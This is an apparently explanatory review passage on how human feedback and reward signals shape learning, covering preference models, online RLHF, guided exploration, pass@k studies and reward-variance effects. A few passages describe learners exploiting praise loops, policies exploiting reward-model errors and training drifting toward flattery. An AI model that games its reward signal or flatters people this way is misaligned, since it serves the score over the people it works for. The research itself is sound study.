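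A learner that considers only immediate feedback can't get stuck repeating a loop to collect more praise. But the feedback then has to indicate the right action in every situation, and it can't convey a goal that the learner might reach in a better way than the trainer had in mind. Knox and Stone (2014) later found that letting a task continue after the learner reached the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off the praise, reduced the looping problem and in some cases solved it.

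Teachers would also remove the loops if they stopped praising a behaviour as soon as it became routine. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examined whether they do this. The dog in the study had to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people rated single steps by 24 different dogs, covering every possible move. For 36 of those people, the ratings would have rewarded a dog overall for going round in circles, even when treats and scolding were weighed by the person's own judgement of which mixtures a dog would enjoy.

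When people taught a single dog that improved over several days, they gradually praised correct steps less but didn't stop. After seven days of perfect performance, praise for those steps was still about 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1. By then, the total reward for one six-step loop was no longer clearly positive, so fading praise does slowly remove the net reward for repeating some loops.

Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 180 people each, in which participants trained real learning algorithms. Some algorithms maximised reward, while others treated the feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher had in mind and used Bayesian inference to find the most likely one. People generally taught the inferring learners the whole task. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but often paced up and down it without entering the house, and teachers didn't reduce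 their praise in response. Learners that could plan ahead were harder to train than those that relied on trial and error, because they were better at exploiting the loops. The pattern was similar when the learner appeared on screen as a four-year-old boy.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate and expect the learner to work out what they mean. This is a good explanation of why people keep praising a learner that exploits them, but it doesn't make their signals easy to interpret. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 people broadly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, while another 16 rewarded the dog for being on any permitted square, even if it was walking away from the house. Thomaz and Breazeal also found people using reward to direct a simulated robot's next action, whereas a standard learner would credit the reward to its previous action.

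### What a comparison measures

In RLHF, people usually compare behaviours, which avoids some of these problems but leaves open what a preference means. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) examine two models of how people compare short clips of behaviour. In the partial return model, people add up the reward earned within each clip. In the regret model, they judge how far the decisions in each clip fell short of the best possible ones.

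Suppose a learner loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two moves towards the goal, and another shows it taking two moves away. Both clips earn −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the learner has wasted two moves and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip about 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what they would do. In the group's earlier work, the regret model also fitted a set of real human preferences better than the partial return model did.

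Regret measures a decision against the best policy, whereas COACH's advantage measures it against the learner's current policy. A judgement based on regret therefore stays the same as the learner improves. But such a judgement still evaluates decisions, as COACH's advantage does, and most RLHF algorithms treat it as a reward.

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, the "reward" it learns is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for anything worse. With a perfect estimate, this mistake doesn't change which policies are optimal, because no run can total more than zero and a learner gets zero only by taking a best action every time.

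Mistaking the optimal advantage for the reward can even help. Potential-based shaping turns the true reward into the optimal advantage when each state's potential is its true value. A learner can then tell at once whether it has made a poor move. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, a standard algorithm learned faster from the optimal advantage than from the true reward, even when the advantage was only estimated. They point out that it would be simpler to skip reinforcement learning and pick the action with the highest estimated advantage.

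If every step's estimated score is too high by the same amount, people can't detect the error by comparing clips of equal length, because it cancels out. In the example, a step towards the goal should score 0 and a step back −2, so a round trip loses 2 points. Adding 1.5 to every step's score leaves those comparisons unchanged, but a round trip now gains a point, and a learner that maximises the total will never finish. Scores that are too low can make a learner end a task that it should continue.

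Knox and colleagues reduced this error by letting clips run past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step, which gives the scores a fixed zero point. They warn that an arbitrary bias towards or away from ending the task is still frequent. Their tests used small grid worlds and simulated preferences generated by the regret model. The results show what follows if people judge by regret, and the evidence that they do comes from the earlier human data.

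How people judge also depends on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game and then asked them to compare routes. Showing each route's partial return or its regret moved people's choices towards the measure shown (p < 0.01 for both). Training people to apply one of the two preference models also moved their choices towards that model. When trained participants switched to an unfamiliar game, only the partial return training carried over, possibly because calculating regret had tired people out. Untrained participants were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for a shift.

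Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging instead shifted people significantly towards regret. These experiments had only nine or ten people per condition, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Still, people's preferences depend partly on the interface, even when their goal is fixed. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, yet the interventions usually changed how often an algorithm could recover a good reward function from the answers.

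### From clips to chatbot answers

Much of this matters less for current language models, whose raters usually compare two complete answers to the same prompt. If the answer is the whole task, its regret is the reward of the best possible answer minus its own reward. That best reward is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the comparison, and the reward and regret models of preference predict the same choice. There is also no loop to exploit when the episode ends after a single score.

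The same arithmetic should weaken the effect that MacGlashan and colleagues found. A rater who compares two answers, judging each against what the model usually writes, would subtract the same baseline from both, so their ranking would not change. The baseline does not cancel with the thumbs-up buttons that many chatbots use, because a user rates one answer at a time. Users might stop rewarding a good habit once they expect it, and a system that treated the lack of a thumbs-up as a lower score could unlearn the habit, as TAMER did.

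The differences return in long conversations and agent tasks, where each answer affects what happens later. Knox and colleagues note that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 treated each turn as a separate task, in effect setting the discount factor to zero. That choice is harmless if people's preferences express regret. But if a developer instead added up the learned scores over a whole conversation, an arbitrary offset in the scores could reward the chatbot for prolonging the conversation or ending it early.

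Raters may be teaching as well as reporting their tastes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their judgements when they believed their answers would train a system, and sometimes overrode their own views to instil a norm. These studies are the closest parallel to the dog trainers, but they concern what people want the system to learn and don't show that people adjust their feedback to its current ability.

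### Fresh comparisons from newer models

Feedback on a language model changes with the current policy mainly because of how developers collect it. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), developers begin each round by updating a pair of policies using all the comparisons so far. They then sample one answer from each policy to every prompt in a large batch and ask which answer is better. They add these comparisons to the dataset before the next round.

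Developers do this because a reward model goes out of date. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model first learns from the initial model's answers, which mostly deserve low scores, so its scores can become unreliable as the policy improves. Lambert describes contracts in which data companies deliver comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and says that Llama 2's data collection had 14 stages. In this setting, "on-policy" data often just means answers from the current family of models.

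Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers from several snapshots of their models at once, taken from different points in training. The resulting policy beat an earlier one trained on a static dataset, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so this result alone doesn't show that the fresh comparisons caused the improvement. The mixture that included the fresh data also did better in another comparison between training runs.

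Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, write that online iterative training is widely reported to beat training on a fixed dataset by a large margin. They replace people with a preference model built from open datasets, because repeated human feedback is too expensive for most open-source projects. If the preference model stays the same while the policy improves, any gain from repeating the process can't come from rising standards, so it has to come from which answers the model compares.

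Suppose raters consistently prefer accurate answers to vague ones, and vague answers to false ones. Vague answers win when an early model writes mostly vague and false answers, but lose when a later model writes mostly vague and accurate ones. The feedback on vague answers reverses, much as it did for the dog's detour, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative shown.

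If the model keeps producing every kind of answer, repeated rounds of feedback should lead to sourced answers whichever comparisons come first. But if early rounds push the model so far toward short, confident answers that it stops citing sources, later batches will contain no sourced answers for raters to prefer. The reward model must then estimate how much people would like sourced answers, and its estimate depends on the answers that earlier versions of the policy happened to write.

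## Feedback that guides exploration instead of defining the goal

In RLHF, people's comparisons determine which answers count as good. By changing the policy, they also affect which answers the model writes next. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) separated these two roles in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), trains robots with human feedback that affects only where the robots explore. The goal is a state of the world, such as three blocks stacked in the right order, and the feedback plays no part in deciding whether the robot has reached it.

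### Leading a robot with breadcrumbs

Suppose a simulated robot has to find its way through four rooms. A reward for reaching the last room gives it nothing to learn from at first, because random movement almost never takes it there. HuGE gets round this by repeating five steps:

1. A person looks at two states that the robot has already reached and picks the one nearer the goal.
2. A neural network called the goal selector learns from these choices to estimate how far each state is from the goal. As with a reward model, the assumption is that the chance of each choice depends on the gap between two scores.
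3. The selector picks a promising state, the "breadcrumb", from all the states reached so far.
4. The robot uses its current policy to return to that state, then moves at random from there.
5. The policy trains on the record of what the robot did.

The choice of breadcrumb is partly random:

chance of picking a state ∝ exp(−c × estimated distance to the goal)

The robot is equally likely to return to any visited state when c is zero, and nearly always returns to the states that the selector rates nearest when c is large.

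The last step is called hindsight relabelling. If the robot aimed for a doorway and ended up in a corner, its movements are still a good example of how to reach the corner. Training relabels the run as an attempt to reach the corner, and the policy learns to imitate it when that is the goal. This step does not use the human comparisons. As the robot explores further, it learns to reach more states, eventually including the one people wanted.

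### Six simulated tasks and a real robot

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on two navigation tasks and four tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the kitchen task, the arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in turn. A program supplied the comparisons for these tests, using a simple hand-written measure of distance. The table shows the average distance from the goal after training, over four runs. Lower is better, and the scale differs between tasks.

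| Task | HuGE | Comparisons used as the reward | Relabelling without guided exploration | Hand-written distance used as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck round walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 11.72 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Building a four-block castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.87 | 12.75 |

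The comparison with unguided relabelling is the most informative because that method trains its policy in much the same way as HuGE, so guided exploration probably explains the difference in their results. The gap between HuGE and the learner that used comparisons as its reward is harder to interpret because the two also used different learning algorithms.

For the kitchen task, the researchers also collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 volunteers in 13 countries, mostly in sessions of about two minutes. The robot learned better from these than from the program's comparisons or from 1,670 comparisons made by four people, although the larger group supplied more data as well as more variety.

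A real robot then learned two tasks from camera images, starting from five demonstrations of each. It learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons over 20 or 30 hours (the paper gives both figures), and to draw the letter U with 150 comparisons over six hours.

### Whether bad feedback only costs time

Torne and colleagues argue that wrong or missing feedback slows exploration but doesn't stop the policy from converging to the best solution. They tested this in the four rooms by adding random noise to the distances behind the program's comparisons. More noise slowed learning but didn't make the final policy less accurate. In one run, the noise was so large that the goal selector rated three separate areas as close to the goal when only one was. The robot explored around all three and learned to reach each of them, so it could still reach the goal on request. A learner that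 used the same scores as its reward might have settled in one of the wrong areas.

In another test, the researchers stopped updating the selector when the robot had got only as far as one of the earlier rooms. The robot still found the goal, though much later.

This is decent evidence that HuGE tolerates random errors in a small environment. Consistent errors are harder to handle, and neither test included people who kept pointing the robot the wrong way. In principle, the robot will eventually explore from the right state, because every visited state keeps some chance of selection. But if the selector's error makes c × distance 10 larger for the right doorway than for a dead end, the robot will return to the dead end about 22,000 times as often as to the doorway. The guarantee then has little practical use, just as a single best policy had little use when answer C almost never appeared in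 the samples.

Feedback could also affect how the robot reaches the goal. The policy imitates routes in its own data, so if two corridors lead to the goal and people always favour the longer one, the policy may mostly learn that one. HuGE measures success by whether the robot is at the goal when the run ends, so it wouldn't detect the difference. People's comparisons would have selected one of two equally successful solutions without being part of the objective.

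The claim that bad feedback only slows learning depends on the goal being specified separately and on exploration eventually reaching it. Ordinary RLHF doesn't meet the first condition. Nobody can write down the state of the world that corresponds to a helpful answer, so the reward model learned from comparisons has to define success. If raters consistently prefer flattery, a flattering policy is the best one by that definition, and further training will move the model toward it.

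### Which answers raters get to compare

In preference training, an answer that never appears among the samples gets no feedback, but sampling can matter even when every answer appears and comparisons are unlimited. Chen and colleagues show this for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average chance of beating the sampled answers. If w(y) is that win rate, the best policy is:

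π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(w(y)/β)

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the win rate in place of the reward. If the developers sample different answers, w changes, and so does the objective.

For example, suppose a careful answer beats both a slick answer and a sloppy one 60% of the time, while the slick answer beats the sloppy one 95% of the time. If the samples are 80% slick, 10% careful and 10% sloppy, the careful answer has a win rate of 59% and the slick one 53.5%. If the samples are 80% sloppy and 10% each of the others, the careful answer's win rate is still 59%, but the slick one's rises to 85%. If the careful and slick answers started out equally probable, a model trained on the second set of win rates would be more likely to give the slick answer, even though most people prefer the careful one in a direct comparison.

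Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids such reversals for all possible preferences. If one answer beats every other head to head, it will rank first under some sampling distribution, and sampling the better answers more often tends to help.

The reversal can't happen if, among any three answers, people prefer the best to the worst at least as strongly as they prefer the best to the middle one or the middle one to the worst. The example breaks this condition, because people prefer the slick answer to the sloppy one much more strongly than they prefer the careful answer to the sloppy one. The standard assumption behind reward models implies the condition. When the condition holds, IPO ranks the answers correctly whatever the samples, but the samples can still affect how strongly it favours the top answer. Two good answers both beat a terrible one almost every time,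 so comparisons with terrible answers barely separate them, and comparisons among good answers separate them more.

This effect can build up over repeated rounds, because a policy that favours the top answers also supplies more of them for the next comparison. Anchoring each round to a fixed policy limits the build-up, but less than one might expect. If the reference policy is again a blend with a weight of α on the current policy, then a policy that has stopped changing must satisfy:

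π(y) ∝ π_fixed(y) × exp(w(y) / (β(1 − α)))

When α is 0.9, people's preferences have ten times the weight they would in a single round anchored to the fixed policy. Chen and colleagues find that a more varied fixed policy can't fundamentally prevent this concentration. Gentler updates, a stronger anchor and a smaller share of the model's own samples all reduce it.

### Testing for new abilities with many attempts

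Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is closer to HuGE, because an answer key or a set of software tests defines success regardless of which answers the model samples. But the model still learns from its own answers, and researchers disagree about whether such training can give it new abilities or only makes existing ones more likely to appear.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they drew n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k would include a correct one:

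pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model, which has only been pretrained, solves each 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. The pattern grew stronger during training, as these results for a seven-billion-parameter model on held-out mathematics problems show:

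| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. But on a set of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model hadn't, and on an easier mathematics test, most of the six training algorithms compared produced models that scored slightly above the base model at pass@256.

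A model that gets hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

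Their explanation is that pretraining makes exploration possible but also limits it. Random text almost never solves a mathematics problem, so the model needs pretraining to earn any reward. But it then mostly tries the kinds of solution that pretraining made likely, so the reward can reinforce only those it tries. By contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger model's solutions improved its results at every number of attempts.

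Later work found similar limits. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Invisible Leash?* that, across the models they evaluated, the problems a model could no longer solve after reinforcement learning outnumbered those it could newly solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model, limited to its most likely answer, got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts at each.

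### One format takes over

The pretraining data of most open models is secret, which makes it hard to tell where a trained model's behaviours came from. So Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own small models on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked problems in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 have solutions in two styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then rewarded the models only for correct answers to grade-school problems.

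The models quickly came to use a single format, usually the one in which they had been most accurate. One 150-million-parameter model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but switched to mostly TinyGSM within one pass through the problems. A second model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, started with a similar mix but ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format almost exclusively, even though it too had been more accurate in the TinyGSM format at the start. After training, it was less accurate than the first model.

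A perfect optimiser with a KL penalty would have kept correct solutions in both formats, because they earned the same reward. Raising the penalty tenfold preserved some variety in one of the models, with similar final accuracy. The result is a good example of earlier training influencing which of several acceptable solutions a model settles on. However, the models had seen different amounts of data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training order.

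A one-billion-parameter model also improved from 33.4% to 43.6% on a harder mathematics test after reinforcement learning on only grade-school problems, so the training did more than select a format.

### Getting past the base model's limits

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training runs were too short or gave the models too little guidance. ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) used prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), it extended what models could do on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly puzzles with letter shapes. ProRL and *The Invisible Leash?* share four authors, so the two positions are less opposed than they look. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports a modest gain from longer training. Restarting from an apparent plateau and continuing for 2,000 steps raised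 accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored formatting.

Sun and colleagues built a more demanding test. They adapted an old video game about factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for it so that no model could have seen the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a four-billion-parameter model failed to solve any problem in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement because every attempt earned zero. Rewarding the model for the share of tests it passed helped at first, but it still almost never wrote a fully correct program.

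The model learned to solve the puzzles when training started with partial credit and then switched to pass/fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, it solved fewer than 1% of them. Then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The final stage rewarded only complete solutions, so partial credit guided the model's search but was not part of the final goal.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher instead. In each of three rounds, they found problems the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, then continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new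 solutions may have come from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitation can add abilities.

On the factory puzzles, training reached solutions that the model would practically never have produced before, but only with guidance. These results don't show that a model can learn something to which it had previously given no probability, because language models give every possible text some probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would contain a solution after enough attempts.

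### The dispute in late 2026

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that short training runs with a pass/fail reward mostly make a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, and that longer or better-guided training can do more than that. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish a limit on what the largest training runs can achieve.

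Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a four-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On 120 AIME problems, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens this way raised the success rate to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain from training.

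Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced about a third of the gain. The later replacements contributed more, and simple rules couldn't reproduce them. For example, the trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points cut its success rate to 4.5%.

With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The two combined solved 67.5%. That lead was statistically significant over the trained model, but could have been due to chance over the base model. The combination also required running both models for every token. Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof that reinforcement learning created new solutions. The result suggests, though, that a model could keep most of the accuracy gained in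 training while losing less of its original variety.

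## How the reward signal decides what is learned first

Reinforcement learning strengthens some good answers faster than others. An answer's probability rises fastest when the model already gives it often and its reward is well above that of the model's other common answers. A better answer that the model rarely gives may hardly become more likely at first. Usually this affects only the order in which a model learns things, but sometimes an early lead determines which answer the model favors at the end of training.

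### The push on each answer

A language model produces a number called a logit for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. The mathematics is easier to follow for a simplified model called a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every complete answer.

Raising the logit of answer y slightly makes y more likely and takes probability from the other answers in proportion to their shares. Working out the effect on the average reward, r̄, gives the gradient:

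push on the logit of y = π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

The KL penalty adds nothing to this at the very start of training, when the policy still matches its reference.

Suppose a policy gives answers A and B 49.5% of the time each, and C 1% of the time. Two reward models rank the three answers in the same order but space them differently:

| Answer | Probability | Score from the first reward model | Push | Score from the second reward model | Push |
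|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 1 | +0.015 | 1 | +0.495 |
| B | 0.495 | 0.98 | +0.005 | −0.98 | −0.485 |
| C | 0.01 | −1 | −0.020 | −1 | −0.010 |

The push towards A is about 33 times as strong with the second reward model as with the first, and A's lead over B grows 99 times as fast. The first reward model also pushes B upwards, because B's score is above average too. From the first model's scores, the policy at first learns mostly to stop giving C, which it already hardly ever gave.

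A good answer also gains slowly if it starts out rare. Suppose a prompt has one right answer, with reward 1, and one wrong answer, with reward 0. With exact gradients and no penalty, a right answer that starts at 1% probability takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. So a model tends to perfect tasks it can already partly do before it makes visible progress on harder ones.

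### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The two sets of scores above have the same accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, but different reward variance. Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy, and it is about 0.04 for the first set and 0.98 for the second. Nearly 99% of that 0.04 comes from C, so variance measures how much signal there is but not what the policy will learn from it. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the variance by a hundred, so comparing reward models requires a common scale.

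Razin and colleagues turned this intuition into their lower bound on learning time. They show that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient can't grow rapidly after a few steps. Without that result, a small gradient at the start wouldn't prove that learning is slow. The bound covers ordinary models that write token by token, and it limits progress on both the true reward and the reward model's scores.

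Razin and colleagues compare two extreme reward models, one perfectly accurate and one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The accurate one gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, so learning can take arbitrarily long. The inaccurate one scores one good answer far above the rest, and the policy soon learns to give that answer, in a time at most proportional to one over the answer's initial probability. They prove that such a pair of reward models exists for any starting policy, which doesn't imply that accurate reward models usually make learning slow. They also prove that at almost any level of accuracy, the policy learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others.

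The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose X and Y are both excellent answers, and one reward model singles out X while another singles out Y. A policy that sometimes produces X but almost never produces Y will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The second is better for a policy that sometimes produces Y but almost never X. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can't capture this difference.

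### Tests on small language models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed to know the true reward, so they used the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. They then trained five new reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The five differed in how many of the comparisons were between the policy's own answers; the rest came from a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, after SFT.

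| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
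| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 when measured on the dataset's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

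These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlations shouldn't be taken as a general rule. The slow progress with the squeezed scores is stronger evidence, because squeezing changed the spacing between scores without changing their ranking.

The early lead didn't last through the experiment. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because the policy began to exploit the reward model's errors. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy.

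A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the highest true reward varied from policy to policy. The one with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, gave the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for that rise to produce the best answers.

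### When spacing changes the goal

The theory assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps, and the results about good and bad teachers also assume a tabular policy. The theory bounds only how long learning takes.

Changing the spacing between scores can also change the end point of training. Without a KL penalty, the two reward models in the three-answer example have the same best policy, which always gives A. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy under the first gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, while the best policy under the second gives A almost every time. With a penalty, then, a reward model that barely separates good answers leads to a smaller change in the policy as well as a slower one, so comparing reward models with different spacing can't isolate the effect of the path.

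### Prompts that give no signal

GRPO handles the spacing between rewards differently, because after subtracting the group's average reward it usually divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, a group of eight samples contains no C about 92% of the time. If such a group contains both A and B, the division gives the gap of 0.02 the same effect as a gap of 1.98. This can help when a reward model's scores are accurate but close together, but it also magnifies any noise in the scores by the same factor.

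Division can't help when every sample gets the same score, because every advantage is then zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward update. For a task with a pass/fail reward, a success rate of p and groups of G samples, the chance of this is:

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

When training compares a model's attempts at the same problem, the reward gives no signal if all of them succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time when the model's success rate is 50%, 43% of the time when it is 10% or 90%, and 92% of the time when it is 1% or 99%. Problems the model has mastered or can't begin to solve therefore produce no signal, which is one reason developers choose prompts by difficulty.

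The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) derives a similar dependence for GRPO as a whole. The average reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within each group. For a pass/fail task, that standard deviation is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 1%.

A prompt that gives no training signal at first can give one later. Larger groups help, since 64 samples at a success rate of 1% include at least one success 47% of the time. Training on other prompts may also raise the success rate, because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles gave no signal at first under a pass/fail reward, but became learnable after a stage of training with partial credit. In such cases, the tasks a model learns first determine which others it can learn from later.

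### Early luck with the same average gradient

A cleaner test of the path is to change the baseline, the number an algorithm subtracts from each reward before updating. The baseline cancels out on average, as V(s) did in COACH, so the objective and the average gradient stay the same. Researchers generally chose baselines to make individual updates less noisy. In *Beyond Variance Reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2021) showed that the choice can also affect which policy training settles on.

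A small calculation shows how. Suppose answer A is worth 1 and answer B is worth 0.7, and the policy starts by giving each half the time. It learns from one sampled answer at a time using natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the updates so that they don't fade as the policy becomes confident. With a step size of 1, the first update has these effects:

| Baseline | Probability of A after sampling A | Probability of A after sampling B |
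|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 20% |
| 0.85 | 57% | 57% |

In both rows, the gap between the logits moves towards A by 0.3 on average. But with a baseline of zero, both rewards are above the baseline, so whichever answer the policy samples becomes more likely to be sampled again. The policy has about a one in three chance of sampling B first and then never sampling A. With a baseline of 0.85, B's reward is below the baseline, so even sampling B makes A more likely.

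The zero baseline makes the updates far more erratic, but Chung and colleagues proved that this noise can't be the whole explanation. They constructed a three-action problem in which the lowest-variance baseline sometimes leads natural policy gradient to settle on an inferior policy, while a baseline with higher variance leads it to the best one with probability 1. Two baselines can be equally noisy and still differ in how strongly each update commits the policy to the action just sampled.

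This is a clear theoretical demonstration that the outcome can depend on the path, but it concerns tiny problems and an unusual update rule. With the ordinary gradient, updates shrink as the policy becomes confident, so in this example A would keep turning up, though less and less often. Smaller steps also lower the risk that A stops appearing. GRPO's group average avoids this particular problem because a group made up entirely of B produces no update, but for the same reason it can't bring A back once A has become too rare to appear in the samples.

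An early lead can grow even when two answers are equally good. Suppose A and B are both correct and earn a reward of 1, and the policy gives A 60% of the time, B 30% of the time and a wrong answer that earns 0 the other 10%. The gradient pushes A up by 0.06 and B by only 0.03, so A's lead grows. The best policy under a KL penalty would keep the ratio at two to one. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* refers to "rich-get-richer" dynamics in its analysis of how the starting policy affects reinforcement learning.

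*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for language models similar to the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. The change in an answer's probability is proportional to its current probability multiplied by a measure of how much training on all the sampled answers favours it, with added noise from the choice of data. The paper uses this equation to study how a model with several ways of solving a problem can collapse into using one. The same dynamics may have helped a single solution format take over in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, although differences in accuracy between the formats also played a part.

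### Forecasting which behaviours will spread

If behaviours compete like types in a population, it should be possible to forecast the winners from the starting model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* tries this for GRPO with a simple rule. In each batch, the weight of a behaviour on a logarithmic scale changes in proportion to:

share of answers that show the behaviour × their average advantage

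By this rule, a habit that appears in 40% of answers with an average advantage of 0.1 gains four times as fast as one that appears in 2% of answers with an advantage of 0.5. A habit can gain even if it isn't the reason for the high scores. If correct answers happen to be longer, for example, the model can learn to write at length as it learns to answer correctly.

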